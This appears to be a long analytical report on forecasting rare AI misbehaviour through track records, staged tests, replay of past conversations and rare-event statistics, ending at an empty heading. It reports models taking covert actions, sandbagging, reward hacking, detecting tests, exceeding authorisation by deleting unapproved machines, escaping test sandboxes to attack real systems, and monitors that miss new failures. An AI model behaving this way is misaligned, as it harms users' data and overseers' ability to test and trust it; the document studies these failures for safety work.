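People who trust long records have a good reply to the two-hypothesis argument: it unrealistically assumes an agent that never gives itself away. An agent that would erase a database for its own purposes will probably also do smaller things that it shouldn't, misjudge an opportunity, or mention its plan in its reasoning. If such an agent gives itself away in one task in 100,000, the two hypotheses no longer predict the same record, and 300,000 clean tasks reduce the probability of having such an agent from 5 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

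Anthropic says that its earlier models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, could not reliably hide coherent bad aims across a large volume of use, so it would have expected warning signs if they had any. It saw no such signs, and infers that its training tends to produce models without such aims.

Research from 2025 supports the premise that models were bad at hiding their faults. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a joint study with Apollo Research, looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 8.7 per cent, and models from Google and Anthropic took them too. These faults were easy to find once researchers set up suitable situations and read the models' reasoning. OpenAI also said it had no evidence that deployed models could suddenly "flip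 a switch" and begin significantly harmful scheming.

The premise was somewhat weaker by April 2026. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview sometimes completed a secret side task unnoticed while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier model had managed. Its success rate was still low, and it couldn't reliably choose the best moment to act. It could keep its misconduct to a very low rate only with hints or an obvious source of random numbers. Anthropic considers these results only moderately strong evidence, because the tests didn't closely match the tasks of real concern and a model might have underperformed on purpose. In one test of research skill, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted a worse result to look less suspicious.

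Leaked intentions are also useful only if someone is looking for them. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have been sealed off from the internet. A letter from US Representative Casar's office says that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a piece of software would be a real attack if its environment were real, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The model had leaked its intentions, as the reply predicts, but the absence of alarms in May and June was weak evidence that nothing was wrong. thezvi makes the same complaint about Anthropic's assurance that it would notice. In the coding agent's case,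 if monitoring catches only one slip in five, the suspicion falls only to 2.8 per cent, rather than to 0.3 per cent.

Training can also make this evidence less reliable. OpenAI and Apollo trained o3 to follow written rules against deception, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The training may have removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it better, and OpenAI acknowledges that the two look the same from outside. So a developer that corrects every small failure it finds may be removing the warning signs as well as the fault.

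The reply covers models that hide bad aims clumsily, provided somebody reads the logs. Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide to avoid any risk of discovery for many months, and that its clean record "would not be sufficient evidence of alignment". The reply is less useful for failures that involve no strategy, because an agent without a hidden plan cannot reveal one, although it may give a milder warning. Anthropic saw models in training give themselves more access when something blocked them, which resembled problems it had also seen in use.

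### What heavy use samples

Heavy use can expose conditions that nobody thought of. Engineers give agents contradictory orders, half-finished migrations and folders with misleading names. If customers of one model complete a billion tasks, a condition that arises at random in one task in 100 million will come up about ten times, and the chance that it never comes up is about 1 in 22,000. Another advantage is that a model can't correctly identify real use as a test.

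Anthropic gives a lot of weight to its staff's experience of using a new model, especially as evidence against narrow faults that its tests might miss. But it cautions that staff use may be less varied and less hostile than tests, and so may not reveal behaviour that appears only in strange, extreme or novel situations. In one of its exercises, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. Anthropic's auditors, who had found the misaligned models in all earlier exercises, failed to find this one. Staff use wouldn't have exposed it either, because nobody at Anthropic was then using models in that way.

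Anthropic considers the condition plausible in real use, and notes that a new tool or a change in the surrounding software could bring it about. Its monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Researchers had planted the fault deliberately, so the exercise is not evidence of how common such faults are. Still, giving the coding agent a permanent memory could activate a fault that a million clean tasks without that memory could not have revealed.

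Heavy use of an AI system reveals failures triggered by the unusual situations that come up in ordinary work, but not those triggered by conditions that the work excludes. It also exposes a dangerous condition only when the failure happens, which is acceptable if the loss is a file with a backup but not if the failure is too serious to happen even once.

### Creating the condition

Testers don't need to wait for a condition to arise if they can create it. Suppose the agent deletes backups in 1 per cent of cases where it is the sole administrator of a full server, and one task in a million is such a case. The company would then expect one deletion per 100 million tasks. If it staged 300 such cases, it would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one deletion.

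Researchers have found failures in AI systems by building scenarios that few users would meet by chance, so a long record of ordinary use could easily have missed them all. OpenAI and Apollo built more than 180 test environments to look for such failures. Anthropic and other researchers set up scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later reported four more kinds of failure in frontier models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

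Small changes to a test can change whether a model misbehaves. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous sabotage when it gave Mythos Preview research tasks. The institute also started some runs partway through, after reasoning and actions that were heading towards sabotage. In those runs, the model continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors, usually covertly. The set-up is artificial because the institute wrote the earlier steps, but a company whose agents take over one another's unfinished work might create something similar by accident.

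Testers have to think of a condition before they can test it, and Anthropic's auditors didn't think of the memory file. Some conditions are also hard to simulate. If *C* is "this is real", a test can't create it for a model that recognises the test, and models do sometimes behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Testing how a model behaves with real, irreversible power over a company's systems would require giving it that power.

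The more realistic a test is, the more its failures resemble real ones, so the test itself can cause damage. An earlier letter from Rep. Casar's office describes a cybersecurity test by the AI Security Institute in which agents running on Mythos 5 acted against real people. One agent reportedly tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

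Staged conditions are therefore the best way to test how a system behaves in new situations that people can describe, including very rare ones. They can also expose a strategic model if it doesn't recognise the test. They only partly address new abilities, because the test has to be repeated each time the abilities change.

### Growth by steps

The argument from before and after seems to need a sudden change, and critics doubt there will be one. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a "binary" view that draws a sharp line between current AI and superintelligence, when reality is much more continuous. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the first one to attempt something terrible will probably be barely able to do it. It will fail, people will find out, and they can correct the next one. A commenter on *The Problem*, an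 essay on the danger from advanced AI, thought three years of work on nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. The number is a personal judgement, but the reasoning behind it is sound as far as it goes.

Yudkowsky replies in *Irretrievability* that continuous change can still be too fast, and that many small attempts can add up to one attempt at the thing that matters. German battalions crossed into France one after another in 1940, but the French had no time to learn from the first and rebuild their defences before the next arrived.

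Bostrom also warns that developers may draw the wrong lesson from early failures. He imagines an AI that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its makers to give the next system similar goals. It might malfunction in a way that reassures its makers about the next system. This would require far more foresight than anyone has shown in a current model. Mythos Preview's poor judgement of opportunities is mildly good news, because a model that can't tell when it would succeed is more likely to try too early.

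Anthropic found that capability increased more between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview than between earlier releases, so it gave less weight to the good record of its previous models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

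Gradual progress helps only if people discover each failure and act on it before the next step. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra, finding in internal tests before release that the model tended to exceed its authorisation. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 in June, before anyone had discovered the April break-in.

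## Replaying past conversations through the new model

Testers can only stage situations they have thought of. The records of an earlier model's use contain many situations that real users created and nobody designed. Deployment simulation puts an unreleased model into these situations and counts its failures, so a developer can forecast failure rates before anyone relies on the model.

### The procedure

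Williams and colleagues set out the method roughly as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model.
2. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message, delete the rest, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of failure, count the failures, and record the rates as forecasts.
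5. Release the model, if the forecasts are acceptable.
6. Grade a sample of its real conversations with the same instructions, and compare the results with the forecasts.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to check a quotation, and the old model looked it up. In the replay, the new model claims to have looked it up but never opened a page. The grader, another language model with written instructions, counts this as lying about tools.

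The developer has to keep the grading the same throughout, or a change in the grader could look like a change in the model. Even then, the final comparison only tests how well the replay predicts what the grader will count as failures. If the grader misses half the failures in both samples, the forecast will still look accurate.

Replayed conversations are also hard for a model to recognise as tests. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of them as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and almost all the traditional tests.

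### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's study used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers used about 700,000 of them, from two weeks in March, to measure the real rates for GPT-5.4, the only model whose forecasts they fixed before seeing the results.

OpenAI first recorded forecasts for the 20 kinds of misbehaviour on March 6, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind to the outcome even though they came after the release.

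Across all the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would have been about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Forecasts and real rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but some failures are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude forecast would correlate strongly if it ranked them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

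Williams and colleagues also tested whether replay could predict if a failure would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts from conversations where earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover only disallowed content, such as hate or extremism. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

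Those percentages represent 12 and 7 of 13 cases, pooled over three releases. In five of the 13, replay was right and the difficult prompts were wrong. Three of those five cases concerned extremism, where the models had passed every difficult prompt before and after the change, so the difficult prompts predicted no change. Much of replay's advantage therefore came from one category in which the difficult prompts were too easy to show a change. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, replay was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

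A developer deciding on a release should worry more about forecasts that are too low than about those that are too high. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the largest errors were underestimates. No forecast was more than about 1.5 times the real rate, but in five of the 20 categories the real rate was more than double the forecast. One release isn't enough to show that replay's largest errors are always underestimates, but anyone using it should allow for the possibility.

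### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model passes off calculations in its browser as searches. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which is learned behaviour that earns reward in training without doing what the developers wanted. Replay predicted a fall from 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the predicted rate.

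Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that replay can discover a new kind of failure. GPT-5.1 was the first model to do it, and it was that model's most common misaligned behaviour in the study. Williams and colleagues later took old conversations in which users had asked ordinary questions, replayed them through GPT-5.1, and ran their automated search on the replies. They concluded that the search would have found calculator hacking before release.

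This retrospective test covered one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew existed, and they describe the result as limited evidence. For GPT-5.4, a search of the real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. By their calculation, this rules out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. The calculation assumes there are at most ten new kinds and that the search never misses one that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

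### Unrealistic replay and changed prompts

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use, or because people ask the new model for different things than they asked the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. These were the prompts people had actually sent the model, so any gap between the replayed and real rates came from the replay itself. They measured the effect of changed prompts by comparing this result with a replay of GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.4.

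Unrealistic replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software than the live product uses, and they say they have since fixed this. Using only the most recent conversations might also reduce the error from changed prompts.

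This is fairly good news, since a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's own conversations through GPT-5.5 for its GPT-5.6 system card, the median error was still a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain. Privacy measures may contribute, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) suggests that removing personal details from conversations makes some replies appear to contain fabricated facts when they don't.

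A developer can cancel out some of these errors by replaying the same conversations through both the old and the new model. If the replay exaggerates a failure equally in both, the comparison is still fair. The choice of comparison can change how a model is judged. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi saw both better and worse behaviour in that model, but thought it came out about even when compared with a replay of its predecessor. OpenAI compared replays and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30 per cent less often than GPT-5.5.

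OpenAI didn't complete the last step of the procedure for GPT-5.5, comparing its forecasts with the real rates, because it had changed its replay software too much for the comparison to be fair. The method needs a track record too, and that is hard to build when a developer keeps improving the method, just as a model's track record is hard to build when the developer keeps replacing its models.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

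A chat reply is only text, but a coding agent edits files and sends commands to other computers. Replaying its work would require restoring those computers to their earlier state, which is often impossible. Giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems would be dangerous because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second language model imitate the tools. When the agent sends a command, the second model writes what the tool would probably have returned. It can consult the original task, so a repeated command gets the same answer and a server that failed the first time can fail again. Reproducing such failures is useful because unexpected ones often lead to misbehaviour. The second model can also run some commands on a copy of the code from the time of the original task, look up past responses to similar commands, and read from network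 services without changing them.

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They showed another model the start of each task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated ending 11.6 per cent of the time when the tool simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5 per cent of the time when the simulator had all of it, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

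That result depends on the judge, a version of GPT-5.4, the model that also simulated the tools. In a later test, with GPT-5.6 Sol as both agent and judge, the simulated ending won only 42 per cent of the time. Convincing endings can also contain too many or too few failures. It is therefore more reassuring that, when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks through the same model, it reported rates of misbehaviour just about within the margin of error of the real ones.

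The GPT-5.6 tests covered a failure similar to the one that worries the software company. OpenAI grades misbehaviour by severity from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that users would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Replay predicted more of these actions from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its staff used the model. However, some of the replayed tasks came from staff use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the prediction didn't rely only on the old model's record.

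In one case, an engineer authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later reported that some unsaved work might be lost. A replay with simulated tools could expose this kind of substitution without destroying anyone's work.

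The grader also has to recognise such failures. OpenAI tested its monitor on 21 real transcripts that people had labelled level 3, and it caught 97.6 per cent of them over repeated runs. The company then removed each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to imitate an unforeseen failure. The monitor still put 95 per cent of severe cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. OpenAI's staff mainly reviewed levels 3 and 4 at the time, so they could have missed many severe failures of a new kind.

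### Public conversations and outside checks

Normally, only the developer has recent private conversations to replay. Outsiders can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through three GPT-5 models. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Their forecasts of which of two models would do better were right 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

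This is a surprisingly good result for conversations with models that were two or three years old. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, also found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a rate similar to its real one. But the public data contain little of the work that a coding agent does, and they are much less useful for predicting how agents behave. Forecast errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents, which include misrepresenting work and lying about tools, than for the rest. That ratio is hard to reconcile with the paper's average error of 3.6 times across all eight misalignment categories, so the two figures were presumably calculated differently.

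Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers. GPT-5.4 judged the replies, and its ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. They also couldn't check the forecasts against real use because they lacked private records from the other developers.

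The closest independent work is *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026), from the Brazilian bank Nubank. It tested four versions of a customer service agent using simulated customers and tool responses instead of replaying real conversations. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Its scores correlated at 0.74 with those from real use, but with only four versions, a correlation at least that high would occur by chance about one time in eight.

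Nubank's simulated customers were also much wordier than real ones. About 89 per cent of real customers wrote 50 words or fewer in a whole conversation, compared with 22 per cent of simulated ones. Replay avoids this problem because its users are real. Still, Nubank's simulations helped it choose changes that later did well in live trials, so a simulation can help to compare versions even if its failure rates are inaccurate. The study didn't test whether OpenAI's forecasts are accurate elsewhere.

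OpenAI chose the categories, supplied the grader and scored its own forecasts. However, it registered its predictions publicly and reported corrections that made its results look worse. After those corrections, replay still predicted rates for GPT-5.4 better than the difficult prompts did (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers say this no longer counts as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes. Replay's original forecasts of March 6 were not significantly better than those from the difficult prompts (*p* = 0.13).

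Independent evaluators would need more than the published rates to check such work. In its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, warned that a large fall in misbehaviour could mean models had learned to evade monitoring. It said ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests don't provide.

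### Failures that replay can miss

OpenAI says that its experiments can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit comes mostly from sample size, and it describes the rarest failures a replay is likely to find, not the failure rate that a replay with no failures can rule out. If 200,000 replayed messages contain no failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 67,000, even if the replay is perfect.

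Each replay also stops after one reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies, so the new model never has to deal with the consequences of its own choices. A model that slowly talks a user into a bad plan over twenty messages might look harmless in every replay. OpenAI found no meaningful improvement when it simulated several replies in a row, but those experiments were preliminary.

Many of the graders also depend on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For example, a false statement counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning shows awareness that it might be untrue. If a future model's written reasoning revealed less, the measured rate could fall even if its behaviour stayed the same. In the WildChat test, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due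 to chance. Graders may therefore be able to learn a good deal from current models' replies and actions alone, though this could change if a model learned to conceal its intentions.

New abilities are harder to cover. People asked the old model for things they thought it could do, so their conversations contain no requests that use a tool it didn't have. Williams and colleagues caution that their good results across the GPT-5 series aren't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Replaying more old conversations wouldn't help if none of them contains the relevant situation.

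### Replaying the coding agent's tasks

The software company could replay the old agent's last 15 days of work (300,000 tasks) through the new version before giving it access to anything. If the replay were perfect and contained no unauthorised deletion, it would support the claim of fewer than 1 such deletion in 100,000 tasks. OpenAI's 120,000 coding tasks would support a limit of only 1 in 40,000.

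A replay can make the agent look safer than it is, and the company has to allow for that. If it replays all 1.5 million tasks from the old agent's 75 days and finds no deletion, the 1-in-100,000 claim holds as long as the real rate is at most five times the rate in the replay. In OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4, the real rate was within five times the forecast for 19 of the 20 categories, all but calculator hacking. But those forecasts were for chat, so the company would need to test its own replay by running the old agent through its own past tasks.

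It could also count each replayed task as a fraction of a real one, as with tasks from an earlier version's record. If replay understates the deletion rate by at most a factor of ten, 1.5 million clean replays count as 150,000 real tasks, which would halve the 15-day trial.

The company can save computing time if it knows which tasks are dangerous. In the earlier example, where only database moves carry a risk, about 3,000 clean moves would be as informative as 300,000 tasks of all kinds. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for rare failures: testers include more risky cases and then correct the estimate to account for this.

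Replay can't support the claim of fewer than 1 deletion in 10 million tasks. That would take 30 million clean replays, even with no allowance for error, and the company has only 1.5 million tasks from the old agent. It could reach 30 million by replaying each task twenty times, since the agent may act differently each time, but this would still test only the same 1.5 million situations. A clean replay also couldn't justify the prior belief of about 94 per cent that would let the company reach this limit within 75 days, because that belief concerns a target of 1 in a billion.

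Deletions are easier to grade than lies, because the company can check which files are missing without reading the agent's reasoning. This works for code the company has copied into the replay. If the agent deletes a remote customer database, however, the deletion is only simulated, so the grader has to judge the command and the simulator's invented response. A simulator that wrongly reports "permission denied" could hide the failure.

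Replay also can't help if the company plans to let the new version manage production servers for the first time, because the company's records contain no such tasks.

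## What tests predict about behaviour in use

Testers can create situations that are missing from past records, but their tests are small. Typical tests contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

A test of 1,000 tasks is a little over an hour's work for the coding agent. If the agent makes no unauthorised deletions in the test, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its deletion rate at about 1 in 333 tasks, roughly 300 times the company's target of 1 in 100,000. The agent may also behave differently because it realises it is being tested.

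### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test normally records only whether each output was acceptable. This loses information, because a query that got a harmless answer once might get a harmful one on the next run. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single run produces the unwanted output. Two agents might both pass the same test, but one with a 1 in 50 chance of failing its worst task is more worrying than one with a 1 in a billion chance.

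They use these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries:

1. Draw test queries at random from the kind the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each one.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
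5. Extend the line to rarer queries, and convert the scores back into probabilities.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason for expecting a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*, where *S* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*, and *a* is negative. The worst of *n* queries should have *S* of about 1/*n*, which puts its score at about −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*.

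Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 tasks and calculates the chance of an unauthorised deletion in each. The highest chance is 1 in 10,000, the tenth highest is 1 in a million, and the top ten scores lie on a line. Then *a* is about −5.68 and *b* is about −19.5, which gives the following forecasts.

| Number of tasks | Score of the worst task | Its chance of an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|---|
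| 100 (from the test) | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −1.00 | 1 in 15 |

This line implies an average of about 1 unauthorised deletion in 750,000 tasks, or two during the agent's 75 days in service. The company would have learned that the agent would meet the 1-in-100,000 limit but not the 1-in-10-million one, even though the agent almost certainly deleted nothing in the test.

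However, about 90 per cent of that forecast rate comes from kinds of task that occur less than once in 1,000, so the test hardly sampled them. The forecast also depends on luck. If the line had instead run through 1 in 32,000 for the worst task, the forecast rate would have been about 1 in 3.3 million. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts depend on which queries end up in the test, because they use only ten scores.

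The probabilities can also be hard to obtain. If the unwanted output is one exact piece of text, testers can calculate its chance from the model's own probabilities for each next word, but this misses every other way of doing the same harm. Otherwise they have to run each query repeatedly, and measuring a chance of 1 in a million would take millions of runs of a single query. Jones and colleagues tried repeated runs on a small scale, with 100 to 500 per query, and correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst query's chance of producing the unwanted output would exceed one half.

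### How good the forecasts were

In their main experiment, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues had one model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger ones. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 per cent of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, including samples of only 100 queries, the figure was 72 per cent.

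An error of a factor of ten is large for a company choosing between two limits that are only a factor of 100 apart. But the line through the top ten scores made less dangerous errors than a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The line underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the bell curve.

A second experiment was closer to the coding agent's situation, because nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. The researchers gave a model 100,000 system prompts, such as instructions to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, forecasts of the bad answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method.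 Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written answers may not reflect what it does in more open situations.

The method corrects for the size of a test, but it assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. If the company's 1,000 tasks include no database moves, the line contains no information about them. An agent that is perfectly careful until some condition arises will have no near misses until then, so its ten highest scores will come from unrelated tasks. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing the test from past use or a small trial, which helps until users start giving the model new kinds of work. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would mean running billions of queries.

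### Finding an example of a rare failure

To prevent a failure, the company needs to know what it looks like, but a forecast gives only its rate. The obvious way to find an example is to run the agent until it fails. If the failure has probability *p* per run, this takes 1/*p* runs on average, or ten million for a 1-in-10-million failure.

A shortcut is to alter the model so that it fails more often, for instance by adding a prompt or training it on examples. But the altered model may fail in ways that the original never would. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether any shortcut avoids this problem. They had a very small language model write 50 million replies to each of 20 real user prompts, then searched the replies for behaviours such as swearing or slipping into Chinese. They found genuine examples of failures that occurred at rates from one in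 10 replies to one in 100,000.

The study used 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour. For each one, a method had to produce the behaviour at least 10 per cent of the time, at no more than twice the usual cost per reply. The study then scored coverage (whether the method would produce the genuine examples) and realism (whether the original model would plausibly have produced the method's examples). Both scores average the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for the same reply. Coverage is averaged over the genuine examples, and realism over the method's.

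No method was both easy and faithful. Prompt-based methods stopped improving after about 100,000 runs of the model. Training on genuine examples overtook them after about a million runs and continued to improve, but it requires finding those examples first, which is the work prompting was supposed to avoid. More elaborate training methods from earlier research did no better.

Xun and colleagues deliberately made the problem easy by using fixed prompts, replies of at most 50 tokens (short pieces of text) and failures that a simple text search could detect. In contrast, an agent might delete data after hundreds of steps. If the company provokes deletions with a special prompt, it learns how the agent deletes data under that prompt, but the agent may do it differently without the prompt.

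### Models that did worse in a test than at work

These methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. It may behave differently if it can recognise that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) looked for differences between how six models behave in tests and in use. In OpenAI's evaluation, agents come across a warning during a long task and succeed if they respect it. Hsu and Arnesen compared the results with similar decisions in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

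All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). People usually fear the opposite, that a model will behave well while someone is watching and badly afterwards.

The models' written reasoning suggests an explanation. They mentioned being in a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real tasks, but their success rate depended on what they thought the test was for. Infobae reports that the rate was 61.3 per cent when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8 per cent when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. The overall rate was 46.1 per cent.

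The mistake is understandable because a warning in a file looks rather like an instruction an attacker might have planted, and an agent that suspects an attack has a reason to ignore the warning.

Those success rates alone don't show that wrong guesses caused the failures, because the situations in which agents tend to guess wrong may also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them an objective changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions for the right and wrong objectives. This is much stronger evidence that the model's belief about the test affects its behaviour.

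Wrong guesses may not account for the whole gap. Tests contain many hard cases by design, so some of the gap may reflect harder tasks. When OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude 4 models, it warned that the results came from deliberately difficult situations and shouldn't be read as directly representative of real misbehaviour. Hsu and Arnesen tried to allow for the difference in difficulty by comparing similar decisions, but they acknowledge that the match is approximate.

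However, OpenAI found that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real work. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it covers only six models.

### Models that did better when they noticed

There is also good evidence for the common concern that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In their joint study of covert actions, OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning partway through a test. Removing the thought that this might be an evaluation led the models to take more covert actions, and inserting it led them to take fewer.

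The training that nearly eliminated covert actions in the tests reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use. OpenAI measured covert actions and deception in different ways, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the company suggests evaluation awareness as one possible reason for the smaller improvement. This awareness rose during the training and may account for some of the apparent progress in tests.

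Models' awareness of being tested also rises when nobody is training them for safety. OpenAI found that "metagaming", its term for reasoning about how a task is graded, rewarded or overseen rather than about the task itself, increased in o3 and later models during training meant to improve their capabilities, even in games. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported rates of awareness ranging from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models. Some models searched the computer for files with names like "grader.py". *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, March 2026) reports that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

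Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic found its models changed their behaviour in some scenarios after recognising an evaluation. The company thinks they may recognise evaluations more often than researchers can detect. A model could also deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous skills. Anthropic suggests it might do this because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly or, more worryingly, because a low score might get it released or reduce the monitoring it faces.

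The newest models appear to be better at noticing when they are being tested. According to the system card quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra did. Thezvi concludes that people should assume future Astra models are always aware unless OpenAI changes course. That goes further than the evidence, but it is a sensible assumption for anyone designing a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found the ability to detect tests in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

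The UK AI Security Institute's results with GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. The model often attacked targets outside its authorised scope, which suggests it was not behaving well just for the test. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model often recognised the task's limits in its reasoning before exceeding them, and that such attacks fell substantially once researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope. So at least part of the result depends on how clearly the instructions set the limits. If Astra also thought that nothing in the simulation was real, the test may have made it look worse than it would be in use, as OpenAI's test of warnings did.

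### Why awareness can push either way

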